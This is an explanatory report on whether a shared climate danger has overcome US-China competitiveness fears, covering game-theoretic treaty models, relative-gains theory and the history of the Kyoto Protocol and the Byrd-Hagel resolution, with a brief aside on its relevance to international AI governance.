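# Climate change as a test of whether a shared catastrophic risk overcomes competitiveness concerns between rival states

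## The question and the record in outline

Climate change is the warming of the planet by carbon dioxide and other gases, most of which people release by burning coal, oil and natural gas. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it is emitted in Ohio or Hebei, so no country can protect its own climate by cutting only its own emissions, and every country gains a little from a cut anywhere. Governments recognised the danger in the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which nearly every state has since joined, but emissions kept rising. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C. That is less than four years of emissions at the present rate.

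When rival states agree that a danger threatens them all, does that agreement outweigh their fear of falling behind each other? The United States and China matter more to this question than any other pair of countries. Together they produce about 45% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and they are rivals in trade, technology and military power. Both spent much of the time since 1992 resisting limits that might favour the other. Kampfner (2021), in *Climate politics*, an essay for the British institute Chatham House, called climate "surely the ultimate test" of whether great powers can compete for dominance and still work together to avoid disaster. "Ultimate" is probably too strong. Warming is slow and the costs of preventing it come early, so a faster danger might give a different result.

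### The basic terms

Agreement about a danger gives a government a reason to want emissions to fall, but not a reason to pay for the reductions itself. Four ideas that people often confuse help explain this gap.

A competitiveness concern is the fear that a costly limit on one country's firms will shift markets, jobs or power to a country without the limit. If a government charges its steelmakers $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes, that steel costs $100 more to make. A foreign mill that pays no charge then undercuts the steelmakers, and jobs go abroad. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) describes American politicians reasoning much like this about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which did not require China to cut its emissions. The fear can influence votes whether or not the jobs would have gone abroad.

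Carbon leakage is the increase in emissions abroad caused by a climate policy at home. Researchers usually express it as a share of the domestic cut. If a carbon charge on steel lowers emissions at the home mill by 100 tonnes, and a foreign mill takes over some of the orders and emits 30 tonnes more, leakage is 30% and global emissions still fall by 70 tonnes. Jobs could also move abroad with very little leakage, for example if the foreign mill runs on hydropower.

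Free riding means benefiting from others' emission cuts without making one's own. For example, suppose each of five countries can make a cut that costs it 10 and brings a benefit of 3 to each of the five. If all five make the cut, each receives 15, pays 10 and ends up 5 ahead. If only four do, the fifth receives 12 and pays nothing. The fifth is better off leaving the cuts to the others, even though it believes in the danger as firmly as they do.

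Absolute gains are what a state gets from a deal, and relative gains are what it gets compared with its rival. If a deal is worth 3 to one state and 5 to its rival, the first state will sign if it considers only absolute gains, because 3 is better than nothing. It may refuse if it considers relative gains, because it would end up 2 behind a country it may one day face in a trade war or armed conflict.

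Free riding and concern about relative gains call for different remedies. A state tempted to free ride will join a deal if the others will cut emissions only when it does too. A government concerned about relative gains may reject even that deal unless the terms keep its rival from pulling ahead.

Disputes between rival states can affect climate policy even when they are about something else. Kampfner recounts how the Biden administration tried in 2021 to keep climate talks separate from its disputes with Beijing over human rights and other matters. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, answered that climate cooperation "cannot be separated from the wider environment of China-US relations". On that view, a concession on emissions is also a concession in the larger rivalry, and a government may withhold it for reasons unrelated to industries such as steel.

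### What would count as the danger prevailing

Almost any climate diplomacy can look like success if the standard is low enough, so this report sets three standards, each more demanding than the last, before looking at the evidence.

The lowest is talk, in which the rivals meet and discuss the danger. John Kerry, the American climate envoy, and his Chinese counterpart Xie Zhenhua had talked more than a dozen times by October 2021, according to Kampfner, who found it unclear what the meetings had achieved. Each side may learn from talking what the other could accept. But talking requires almost no sacrifice, and rivals discuss many issues on which they never make concessions.

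Easy promises, in which a government pledges to do what it would have done anyway, rank above talk. In September 2021 Xi Jinping, China's president, told the UN General Assembly that China would build no more coal-fired power projects abroad. One commentator, Kampfner, judged this a fairly easy concession, because the countries that had been buying the plants were already growing wary of them. Settling the matter would require knowing how many plants China would have built without the pledge. Every promise in this history raises the same difficulty, because its worth depends on a forecast of what would have happened otherwise, and each government has an interest in the forecast that makes it look best.

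The highest grade is costly restraint, which a state earns by accepting a costly limit on its own emissions even though it expects its rival to gain from that limit. An American cap on emissions would qualify if Congress passed it after hearing from its own economists that some factories would move to China. A Chinese decision to close coal plants early while American industry went on burning cheap gas would also qualify. The limit has to bind in practice, so a target that a government announces and then misses gets a lower grade. The expectation matters as much as the cost, so grading requires evidence of what officials and legislators believed when they decided, as well as of how things turned out.

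Two kinds of case are easy to mistake for costly restraint. One is the matched deal, in which both sides make sacrifices and neither expects to lose ground. Such a deal is worth much more than a promise that requires no sacrifice, and it might be enough for the climate. But it shows that rivals will act against a shared danger once their fear of each other has been addressed, not that the danger outweighs the fear. The other is green industrial competition. Kampfner thought national self-interest and the race for clean-technology profits were the most likely spurs to radical change, and he may well be right. But if a government builds solar factories to capture the world market, emissions fall because of competitiveness concerns, not because the shared danger has overcome them.

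### The record since 1992

In outline, the main events are these.

- 1992: Governments adopt the climate convention. It sets no binding cuts, and it establishes the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities: all states must protect the climate, but their duties differ with their past emissions and their means.
- 1997: The Kyoto Protocol gives binding targets to industrialised countries only, months after the US Senate resolved to oppose any treaty of that shape.
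- 2001: President George W. Bush rejects the protocol, citing the exemption of China and India and the harm to the American economy.
- 2006: China overtakes the United States in annual emissions, and it has had the largest share ever since, according to ECIU's *'We're only 1% of emissions'* (2026), an analysis by a British think tank.
- 2009: The Copenhagen conference, which many governments had hoped would produce a successor to Kyoto, fails to adopt its closing accord by consensus.
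- 2014: Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announce national targets side by side in Beijing, an American cut by 2025 and a Chinese peak in emissions around 2030.
- 2015: The Paris Agreement asks every country, rich or poor, to submit a pledge of its own choosing. Perlo notes that its core provisions on cutting emissions are not binding.
- 2017 to 2021: Donald Trump announces that the United States will leave the Paris Agreement; the exit takes effect in November 2020, and Joe Biden brings the country back in February 2021.
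- 2025 to 2026: Trump, in office again, orders a second exit, which takes effect in January 2026. In the same month his government announces plans to leave the 1992 convention as well, as Evans (2026), in *World's biggest historic polluter*, reported for the climate news site Carbon Brief.
- November 2026: The yearly conference of the convention's members, held in Antalya, Türkiye, ends without an overall agreement. The United States sent no delegation, and Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* called it the first such failure since Copenhagen.

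This list includes plenty of talk and several promises. It is much less clear whether anything in it amounts to costly restraint, and the announcements of 2014 and 2015 are the most debatable entries.

### What the two countries emit

How much each country owes depends heavily on how one counts its emissions. The figures below come from *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026), the yearly accounting of where the world's carbon goes. They cover carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement but not from forest clearing. This report converts the source's per-person and cumulative figures from tonnes of carbon to tonnes of carbon dioxide by multiplying by 3.664.

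| Fossil carbon dioxide | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Annual emissions, 2025 (estimate) | 5.0 billion tonnes | 12.3 billion tonnes |
| Share of world emissions, 2024 | 13% | 32% |
| Emissions per person, 2024 | 14.3 tonnes | 8.8 tonnes |
| Cumulative emissions, 1850–2024 | about 440 billion tonnes | about 290 billion tonnes |
| Share of the cumulative world total | 24% | 15% |

China emits about two and a half times as much as the United States each year, but the average American emits about 1.6 times as much as the average Chinese person. Excluding land use, total American emissions since 1850 are about one and a half times China's. Including land use raises both totals, which Evans puts at 542 billion tonnes for the United States and 336 billion for China. Per head of today's population, the American total is about seven times the Chinese one.

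Each side can cite accurate figures to argue that the other should act, without denying the danger. An American politician can point to annual emissions and say that no treaty will work unless it binds China, while a Chinese negotiator can point to cumulative emissions and say that the country that did the most damage should pay first. Recent trends strengthen the American argument. Over the decade to 2024, China's emissions grew by 2.5% a year on average while those of the United States fell by 1.2% a year. In tonnes, the yearly Chinese rise was roughly four times the yearly American fall.

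That trend may be turning. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026*, report preliminary estimates in which both countries' emissions decline this year. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) attributes the worldwide fall to the spread of solar and wind power and to the conflict in Iran, which has disrupted oil supplies. The decline should not be taken as evidence of restraint, because a war that makes oil scarce lowers emissions without any government deciding to give something up. Cheap solar panels may do the same, though subsidizing them is a government decision.

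### Why people who study AI look at this case, and what one case can show

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe that would spread across borders. The United States and China lead its development. If both came to accept the danger, would either slow down when the other might not? Nobody can observe the answer yet, but there is a record of how the same two states have responded to climate change in the more than thirty years since both acknowledged its danger in a treaty.

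Perlo, a policy analyst writing after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, argues that governments should begin negotiating binding agreements on AI before scientists agree about the risks, because the climate talks took 21 yearly conferences to reach even the Paris Agreement. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect. The dispute over China's status as a developing country never raised the national security fears that now surround AI, and a handful of countries control the most advanced computing power, whereas every country emits carbon. The security fears should make an AI agreement harder to reach, though having fewer parties should make it easier.

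A more basic limit on what we can learn from the climate record is that it happened only once. Free riding, the expense of cutting emissions, industry lobbying, the slowness of the damage and the rivalry between Washington and Beijing were all present together, and nobody can rerun the decades without one of them to see what changes. In the United States, for example, Bush's rejection of Kyoto, both of Trump's exits and Biden's return all came soon after the White House changed hands between the parties. The rivalry with China did not change with each inauguration, so it cannot by itself explain the timing, though it may still explain why one party found these treaties so easy to attack. The sequence of events is consistent with party politics, rivalry or a mixture of the two.

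A single case can refute a sweeping claim, and the years after 1992 are evidence against the idea that rivals reliably and promptly restrain themselves once they acknowledge a shared danger. One case can also suggest causes worth testing, but establishing which of them produced the outcome requires comparisons. Researchers can compare the climate case with another treaty that the same governments kept, or compare industries that faced a carbon price with those that did not. They can also run experiments that change one condition and hold the rest fixed.

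## What formal models predict when rivals share a danger

In a formal model, a theorist gives each government a payoff for every combination of choices, assumes that each government chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff, and works out the outcome. Changing one payoff and repeating the analysis is a good way to find out which conditions matter. But because the theorist chose the payoffs, the model can't show which conditions held in Washington or Beijing in a given year.

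Free riding, the fear of catastrophe and rivalry between states each have their own model, and the predictions differ a good deal.

### Emission cuts as a prisoners' dilemma

Economists who study climate treaties have mostly started from the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Scott Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a simple version. Each country either cuts its emissions or does not. In the simplest case, a cut costs the country that makes it *c* and gives every country a benefit of *b*. If *z* countries cut, each of them gets *bz* − *c*, and each of the others gets *bz*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, one of Barrett's examples, two countries, A and B, face the payoffs below, with A's payoff first in each cell.

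| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A does not cut** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cuts emissions, A gets 2 by cutting too and 3 by doing nothing. If B does not cut, A gets −1 by cutting and 0 by doing nothing. A is better off doing nothing either way, and so is B, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 2 by both cutting.

Both governments in this table know exactly what a cut is worth. Better climate science would change the outcome only if it convinced a government that its own cut was worth more than 4 to itself, in which case that government would cut without a treaty. Raising the benefit from 3 to 3.5 increases the loss from failing to cooperate but doesn't make that failure less likely.

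Two firms in this position could sign a contract and have a court enforce it, but states have no such court. *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, points out that the International Court of Justice cannot make a state defend itself in court or bear a punishment. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

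### Why treaties stay small or shallow

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that self-enforcing treaties can do little when many countries share the problem. An example with five countries shows why. Suppose each country's cut costs it 10 and brings 3 to each of the five, as in the earlier example of free riding. If three countries cut together, each would receive 9 and pay 10, so they would not cut. If four did, each would receive 12 and pay 10. Each of the four knows that if it leaves, the other three will stop cutting and it will get nothing, so it stays to keep its net gain of 2. The fifth country free rides and gets 12 without paying. The treaty therefore has four members, and the five countries gain a total of 20, compared with 25 if all of them cut.

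Now suppose that a new technology lowers the cost of a cut from 10 to 4. Full cooperation would be worth 55 instead of 25, but the treaty shrinks to two members. Two countries now profit from cutting together, since each receives 6 and pays 4, so a third member could leave without causing the treaty to collapse. The five countries together get 22 of the possible 55.

Barrett proved more generally that the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gain from it is small. In one of his examples, all 150 countries cooperate, but each gives up 149 units of benefit to receive 150.

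A treaty can also stay small when countries choose how much to cut. FAO gives an example with ten identical countries. With no treaty, each cuts 40 units and the ten together gain 38,000. Three countries then sign and raise their cuts to 120 each, which increases the total gain to 57,200. A fourth country would gain 5,600 inside the treaty and 6,200 outside it, so it doesn't join. If all ten cooperated fully, they would gain 200,000.

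Climate negotiators meet every year, which should help because countries can punish next year a country that cheats this year. If governments are patient enough, the harshest threat, to stop cutting emissions forever, would hold together a treaty of any size. Barrett objects that nobody would carry it out. After one lapse, every country would do better to forgive and start again, and a country thinking of cheating can see that. He therefore allowed only punishments that the punishers would rather carry out than call off, and this again limited the number of countries that could cooperate. At most four countries can sustain full cooperation when a cut costs the country making it 10 and brings each country 3, and at most two when the cut costs 4.

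He also concluded that a threat strong enough to keep a country in the treaty is strong enough to stop it from cheating, because the most damage a member can do by cheating is to emit as if it had left. This assumes that the other members can see what it emits.

These models are crude. Barrett assumes that countries are identical, and he said little about treaties that achieve less than full cooperation. The results also depend on the formula used. FAO compares four ways of writing costs and benefits, and the number of countries that sign ranges from none to all. One finding holds under most of these changes. FAO concludes that when a great many countries sign a treaty, it is probably what this report earlier called an easy promise, requiring little more than they would have done anyway.

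### A known threshold changes the game

A self-enforcing treaty is hard to sustain because its members must punish deserters themselves, and a member that stops cutting emissions as punishment also hurts itself. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, compares this to shooting oneself in the foot. A catastrophe might serve as the punishment instead. To add this to the first table, we can assume that an abrupt change in the climate will cost each country 10 unless both cut emissions.

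| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 2, 2 | −11, −7 |
| **A does not cut** | −7, −11 | −10, −10 |

If B cuts, A now gets 2 by cutting and −7 by doing nothing, so A cuts. The dilemma has become a coordination game, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does, even though neither government has become less selfish. Any loss greater than 1 would have been enough, because A stood to gain only 1 by free riding.

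The bad outcome is still possible. If A expects B to do nothing, A does nothing too, since cutting alone costs money and does not prevent the disaster. To avoid this, each government has to fear the danger and trust the other to act. But promises are much more credible here than in the prisoners' dilemma, because a government that expects its partner to cut is better off keeping its own promise.

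Barrett published a model of this kind in 2013. In it, countries can coordinate to avoid a catastrophe if they know where the threshold is, but cooperation collapses if they do not (Barrett and Dannenberg 2014, *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*). *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2014) works out how much uncertainty makes cooperation collapse. In its numbers, the last unit of emission cuts costs a country 1 and returns 0.05 to it, so a country that cuts one unit less saves 0.95. Crossing the threshold costs each country 15.

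Suppose everyone knows the threshold and the group is doing just enough to avoid it. Doing one unit less saves a country 0.95 but brings a loss of 15, so no country does it. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 100 units. Doing one unit less then raises the risk of disaster by only one percentage point, an expected loss of 0.15. Every country drops a unit, and then another, until nobody is doing anything. The critical range is the loss divided by the saving, 15/0.95, or about 15.8 units. Avoiding the disaster can be an equilibrium if the range is narrower than that, but if it is wider, the countries are back in a prisoners' dilemma. Laboratory games have since supported this prediction.

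According to the theory, doubt about where the disaster starts can leave countries in a prisoners' dilemma, while doubt about its size should not have the same effect. For climate change, doubt about the starting point is large. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that the polar ice sheets tipped in the past when carbon dioxide was somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million, and they think much of the uncertainty will never go away. If they are right, climate change could be both catastrophic and a prisoners' dilemma, and a government's sincere belief in the catastrophe would not get it out of the dilemma.

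### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Free riding is a poor explanation for why two countries fail to cooperate. In Barrett's model, a pair can always sustain full cooperation, because if either stops cutting emissions, the other stops too and both lose. A binding agreement between the United States and China would have covered a large share of global emissions. If they have found one so hard to reach, the obstacle may have been something other than free riding.

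Realists, who hold that states must look to their own survival because no government stands above them, have a candidate. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that a state's fundamental goal in any relationship is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". He expressed the value of a deal to a state in a formula:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

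Here *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its rival's, and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap between them. A state with *k* = 0 considers only absolute gains. Say a deal gives A 4 and B 6. With *k* = 1, A values the deal at 4 − 2 = 2 and signs. With *k* = 3, A values it at 4 − 3(2) = −2 and refuses if doing so would leave it no worse off than it is now, even though the deal would raise its own payoff by 4.

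Grieco's prose suggests that a state will reject almost any deal from which its partner gains more, but his formula allows a state to accept some of these deals. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, gives the example of a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. If *k*, the weight the first state puts on the gap, is 0.7, that state values the deal at 25 − 0.7(35) = 0.5 and should accept it, even though the gap is larger than its own gain.

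Lieshout's more serious complaint is that Grieco looks only at how a deal divides the gains and ignores what happens if there is no deal. A state may join an alliance that saves it from certain destruction by a common enemy, even if it hates that its ally will gain far more. A climate catastrophe could pose the same kind of threat.

### Rivalry and disaster in one example

The following example shows what happens when a state that cares this much about its rival also faces a disaster. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any estimate of climate damage.

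In the same example, the deal gives A 4 and B 6, and *k* = 3, so A values the deal at −2 and would refuse it if refusal carried no risk. Suppose that refusal now has a probability *p* of leading to a disaster that costs each side 100, and that the deal prevents this disaster. If A refuses, both sides expect to lose 100*p*. Because their losses are equal, the gap between them is zero, and A values refusal at −100*p*. A therefore accepts the deal if *p* exceeds 2%, even though B gains more from it.

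In the next case, A loses 20 if the disaster happens and B loses 100. A still expects to lose from refusing, but it expects B to lose five times as much, so refusal is now worth −20*p* + 3(80*p*) = 220*p* to A. This value is positive for any *p* above zero, so A refuses, and its incentive to refuse grows as the disaster becomes more likely.

The cut-off between these two cases is *k*/(1 + *k*). Fear of the disaster pushes A towards the deal only if A expects to lose more than that fraction of what B loses, which for *k* = 3 means more than 75%. If A would lose 80 and B 100, refusal is worth −20*p* to A, and A accepts once *p* exceeds 10%. If A cares less about its position relative to B, with *k* = 1, the cut-off falls to 50%.

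A also has to believe that the deal will reduce the risk enough. If signing lowers the probability of the 100-point disaster from 30% to 29%, A refuses, because it needs a reduction of more than two percentage points. This condition is hard for climate treaties to meet, since any single agreement removes only part of the risk. A government can agree that warming is a catastrophe, expect to suffer as much as its rival, and still doubt that a particular treaty will make enough difference.

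With the terms of the deal fixed, shared danger outweighs strong rivalry only if both sides expect to suffer comparably and believe that the deal reduces the danger. If the terms can change, B could pay for the deal it badly wants in the lopsided case. If *p* is 10%, B can hand over about 3.5 of its 6, and both sides will then prefer signing to refusing. In theory, such a payment exists whenever the deal makes the two sides better off in total. In practice, a legislature would have to vote to pay a rival that expects to suffer less, and I would not count on it doing so.

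### How far the relative-gains view reaches

Two political scientists answered Grieco with models in 1991. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains hinder cooperation when there are only two states, but found that the effect fades as more states join the competition. Suppose A compares itself with the average of four other states and signs a trade deal that gives it 4 and B 6, while the other three get nothing. A falls 2 behind B but moves 4 ahead of each of the others. Its gain is 2.5 above the other four's average of 1.5, so with *k* = 3 the deal that A refused before is now worth 4 + 3(2.5) = 11.5.

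Climate deals fit this argument badly, because outsiders also benefit from emissions cuts. If the other three states also end up with 6, the average is 6 again and A is back at −2. Snidal also allowed that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states matter far more than the rest, which fairly describes the United States and China.

He also finds that relative gains do much less harm when the underlying game is not a prisoners' dilemma. In the threshold table, a state with *k* = 0 keeps its side of the bargain if each country loses more than 1 in the disaster. With *k* = 3, the loss has to be more than 13, so the state would defect at the table's figure of 10. Rivalry in that game means the disaster must be worse before a state cooperates, but a large enough catastrophe is still sufficient.

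In Robert Powell's 1991 model, by contrast, states care only about their own payoffs, but a state that gets ahead today may be able to use force against the other tomorrow. A gap in gains is dangerous when war would do little enough damage to be a real option. When war would ruin both sides, the gap matters much less and cooperation becomes possible. On this view, *k* depends on weapons, geography and how the gains can be used, rather than being a fixed trait of a government. It would probably be higher for a deal about missiles than for a deal about cement.

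In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons to care about relative gains. Snidal replied with a new proof that did not rely on the disputed assumptions. None of the three could prove how large *k* is between two particular governments.

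### Rivalry or ordinary cost

A politician who warns that a climate treaty will send factories to China may worry that their own country will lose the factories, or that China will gain them and grow stronger. People often describe both worries as fear of falling behind. Losing the factories lowers *V*, and a government with *k* = 0 would object to that just as strongly. China's gain raises *W*, which matters only to a government with *k* above zero.

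Observers can distinguish the two concerns by asking what would change the government's mind. Compensation for the lost factories should satisfy a government worried about cost. A government worried about relative gains might also accept a change that gives it nothing but takes something from its rival. In the example above, reducing B's payoff from 6 to 4 raises A's utility from −2 to 4 without adding anything to A's own payoff.

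Some early cases seem to reflect concern about ordinary economic costs. In 1992 the European Community was considering a tax on carbon and energy. Barrett recounts that it exempted the main energy-using industries to spare them a "competitive disadvantage", then made the tax conditional on other rich countries adopting the same one, especially the United States and Japan, which were Europe's allies. Six years later Denmark, Austria and other members of the European Union wanted to make their national targets conditional on measures across the Union, because they feared that output would move to their neighbours. Denmark was probably not worried about the relative power of the Netherlands. Grieco held that *k* is above zero even between allies, so the European cases do not refute him, but the fear of losing business is enough to explain them without *k*.

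American statements are harder to interpret. Robert Byrd, who co-wrote the Senate's 1997 resolution against a one-sided treaty, defined serious harm to the economy as "capital flight and a loss of jobs in the United States". Taken literally, his words concern America's own losses, but a senator who feared China's rise could have used them too, since concern for jobs is easier to defend in public. These models also omit conflict within the country between the industries that would pay for a treaty and the people it would protect, which may explain some of the same votes.

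For the United States and China, the two motives also tend to occur together, because a steel mill that moves from Ohio to Hebei is both an American loss and a Chinese gain. The clearest evidence of relative-gains fears would be a government rejecting terms it expected to benefit from, because its rival would benefit more.

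## Kyoto and the dispute over which countries must cut emissions

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to limit their emissions and placed no new limits on China or India. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Researchers using formal models distinguish fear of ordinary economic loss from fear of a rival's gain. Senators, presidents and diplomats explained their positions at length in public, so their statements are a good place to look for both motives.

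### What governments agreed before Kyoto

Article 3.1 of the 1992 climate convention states that countries should protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and that developed countries should therefore take the lead (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). Responsibilities depend partly on what a country has already emitted, and capabilities on what it can afford. A country that grew rich recently would have a small obligation based on its past emissions but a large one based on its means, and the convention has no formula for weighing the two.

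Article 4 puts the principle into practice by requiring every member to count its emissions and plan how to limit them. Annex I countries, which are the rich economies that were in the OECD in 1992 plus the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, must also adopt policies to limit their emissions. The European Community, Japan and most other countries wanted a target of returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States opposed it, and the target became a voluntary goal in the final text, according to the United Nations University, the UN's academic arm. The richest members also promised "new and additional" money to help developing countries meet their obligations.

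The convention set no level of income or emissions at which a country should join Annex I, and its members can add a country to the list only with that country's consent.

By 1995 governments agreed that the existing commitments were inadequate. At their first yearly conference, in Berlin, they adopted the Berlin Mandate, which started talks on numerical limits for Annex I countries by dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, recorded that the process would introduce no new commitments for countries outside Annex I, the term that caused the later trouble.

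### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

The Senate responded on 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, by a vote of 95 to 0. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) usually goes by the names of Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It advised against signing a climate agreement in either of two cases:

- the agreement sets new limits for Annex I countries without "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same compliance period;
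- the agreement would seriously harm the American economy.

The resolution had no legal force. But a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so the president now knew that an agreement on the Berlin terms would fail.

Sixty-five senators from both parties sponsored the Byrd-Hagel resolution. The debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), was largely about jobs. Hagel cited the National Association of Manufacturers, the American Farm Bureau and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of trade unions, all of which opposed the draft treaty. He also quoted a draft report for the Department of Energy on six industries, including steel, aluminium and cement. The report predicted that limits on American plants would move output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the treaty without reducing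 emissions much.

Estimates of the job losses varied widely. Jack Kemp, a former Republican congressman whose newspaper article Hagel put in the record, estimated 250,000. The AFL-CIO estimated 1.25 to 1.5 million, and Wendell Ford of Kentucky spoke of as many as 600,000 a year. The Clinton administration had just given up trying to produce its own estimate. The senators therefore voted without an agreed estimate of what the treaty would cost, and most of the figures they had came from its opponents.

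Although the vote was unanimous, senators disagreed deeply about climate science and the treaty. Byrd believed that people were probably changing the climate and that governments should act at once. He would let China and Mexico start with modest commitments suited to their level of development, provided that these were binding and began at Kyoto. Hagel thought scientists had not shown that there was a problem. John Kerry, the future climate envoy, supported the resolution but remarked that some of the sponsors did not want any treaty. He read "the same compliance period" loosely enough to let a poor country take five or more extra years to reach its goal.

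Byrd, Hagel and Ford all described China in their speeches as a growing source of emissions or a country with an unfair exemption. Byrd feared that developing countries would "siphon off American industries". When Hagel raised national security, he was worried about the military's own use of fuel and about a UN agency inspecting American companies. None of the three spoke of China turning its economic gains into military power. Kerry's main example of unfair competition was Europe, which wanted to let its members trade emissions among themselves while keeping the United States out.

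### Kyoto, Clinton and Bush

The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in December 1997, set industrialised countries a joint target of cutting emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. The European Union accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7%, and Japan and Canada 6% each. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8% more than in 1990. A country could meet part of its target by buying another country's spare allowances, paying for emission-cutting projects in developing countries, or counting carbon that its forests absorbed.

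Stuart Eizenstat, who led the American delegation, later told Harrison and Sundstrom (2007), in *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change*, that he cared about the size of the American cut relative to others as well as its absolute size. A 7% cut looked like a good deal to him because Europe had accepted slightly more and Japan slightly less, so American firms would not be at a disadvantage against their main competitors. Relative-gains theorists describe this kind of comparison, but Eizenstat was comparing the United States with its allies, and he could have done so purely out of concern for American sales.

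The deal did not meet the Senate's condition on developing countries, and Clinton's officials hoped to meet it in a second step. A White House summary held by the National Security Archive, a research institute, describes binding limits for rich countries as the beginning. The United States would refuse to be bound until developing countries took part meaningfully. It also delayed signing to encourage them to do more, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). When it did sign, on 12 November 1998, the White House (1998) repeated that Clinton would not submit the treaty to the Senate without "meaningful participation" by key developing countries.

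That phrase was a weaker requirement than the scheduled commitments the Senate had wanted, but the administration still could not get enough countries to meet it. The National Security Archive (2021) concludes that officials came to realise they could not overcome the obstacles before leaving office. The Senate never voted on the protocol itself.

George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol within two months of taking office. In a letter to four Republican senators on 13 March 2001, he wrote that it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig*, 2001). He also mentioned "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". He cited the Senate's 95-0 vote for the Byrd-Hagel resolution as proof of a consensus, although Byrd and Hagel had agreed on very little about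 the climate itself.

In the same letter, Bush declined to limit carbon dioxide from American power plants, citing electricity prices, energy shortages in California and the country's reliance on coal. He did not give China's exemption as a reason for this decision, which suggests that domestic cost alone could lead him to refuse a limit.

Three months later Bush (2001), in *Remarks on Global Climate Change*, accepted that the planet was warming and that human activity was largely responsible for the increase in greenhouse gases. He objected that Kyoto's targets were arbitrary, that many countries could not meet them and that Americans would lose jobs. He also said that nobody knew what level of warming was dangerous. In the threshold models, this kind of doubt is enough to make cooperation collapse, but a president who had already decided to refuse could also use it as a justification.

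### The development case and the American reply

China and India negotiated alongside the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries. The bloc argued first that most human greenhouse gas emissions to date had come from rich countries, as governments had accepted in the UNFCCC preamble. Governments had also accepted there that emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low, and that these countries' share of the total would grow as they met their social and development needs. At Berlin, developing countries added that ending poverty had to come first and that they had less money to pay for cuts, according to the India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*.

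Developing countries have a strong argument that the countries that have emitted the most over time should bear more of the cost of addressing climate change. If every country had to cut emissions by the same percentage, early industrializers would keep the benefits of a century of emissions, while countries that industrialized recently would share the cost of fixing a problem they did much less to cause. A country where hundreds of millions of people lack electricity can also reasonably object to an emissions limit that delays their connection to the grid.

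Bush objected that Kyoto exempted China and India. *Look who's talking!*, a reply from the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian campaign group, called the emissions of these "population centres" insignificant. China was already the world's second-largest emitter, so for China that claim was hard to defend unless emissions were counted per person.

The Americans argued that a treaty would not reduce global emissions if emissions in exempt countries rose faster than they fell in the others. Carbon leakage could add to that rise. Kerry argued that leaving developing countries out would lock in high emissions, because they were about to build power stations and transport systems that would last for decades. Ford doubted that a second stage would follow, because nothing obliged China to join a later agreement once the rich countries had committed themselves.

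Events supported the American forecast of growth in China's emissions. Hagel expected China to overtake the United States as the largest emitter by 2015, and it did so in 2006. This growth meant that China's emissions had to be limited at some point, but not that China should have paid to limit them. The two arguments are compatible, and a treaty could have addressed both by giving China a generous limit and letting rich countries buy its unused allowance.

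Harrison and Sundstrom note that the United States was asking developing countries to keep their emissions growth reasonable, not to freeze their emissions. A limit above the emissions China expected would have cost it nothing at first and given it permits to sell. China still had a reason to hesitate, because once a country accepts a first limit, others will ask it to accept a tighter one.

### The same cut under three rules

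Suppose the world wants to cut its fossil carbon dioxide emissions from about 38 billion tonnes a year to 28 billion. The United States now emits 5.0 billion tonnes a year and China emits 12.3 billion. How much of the cut should each country make?

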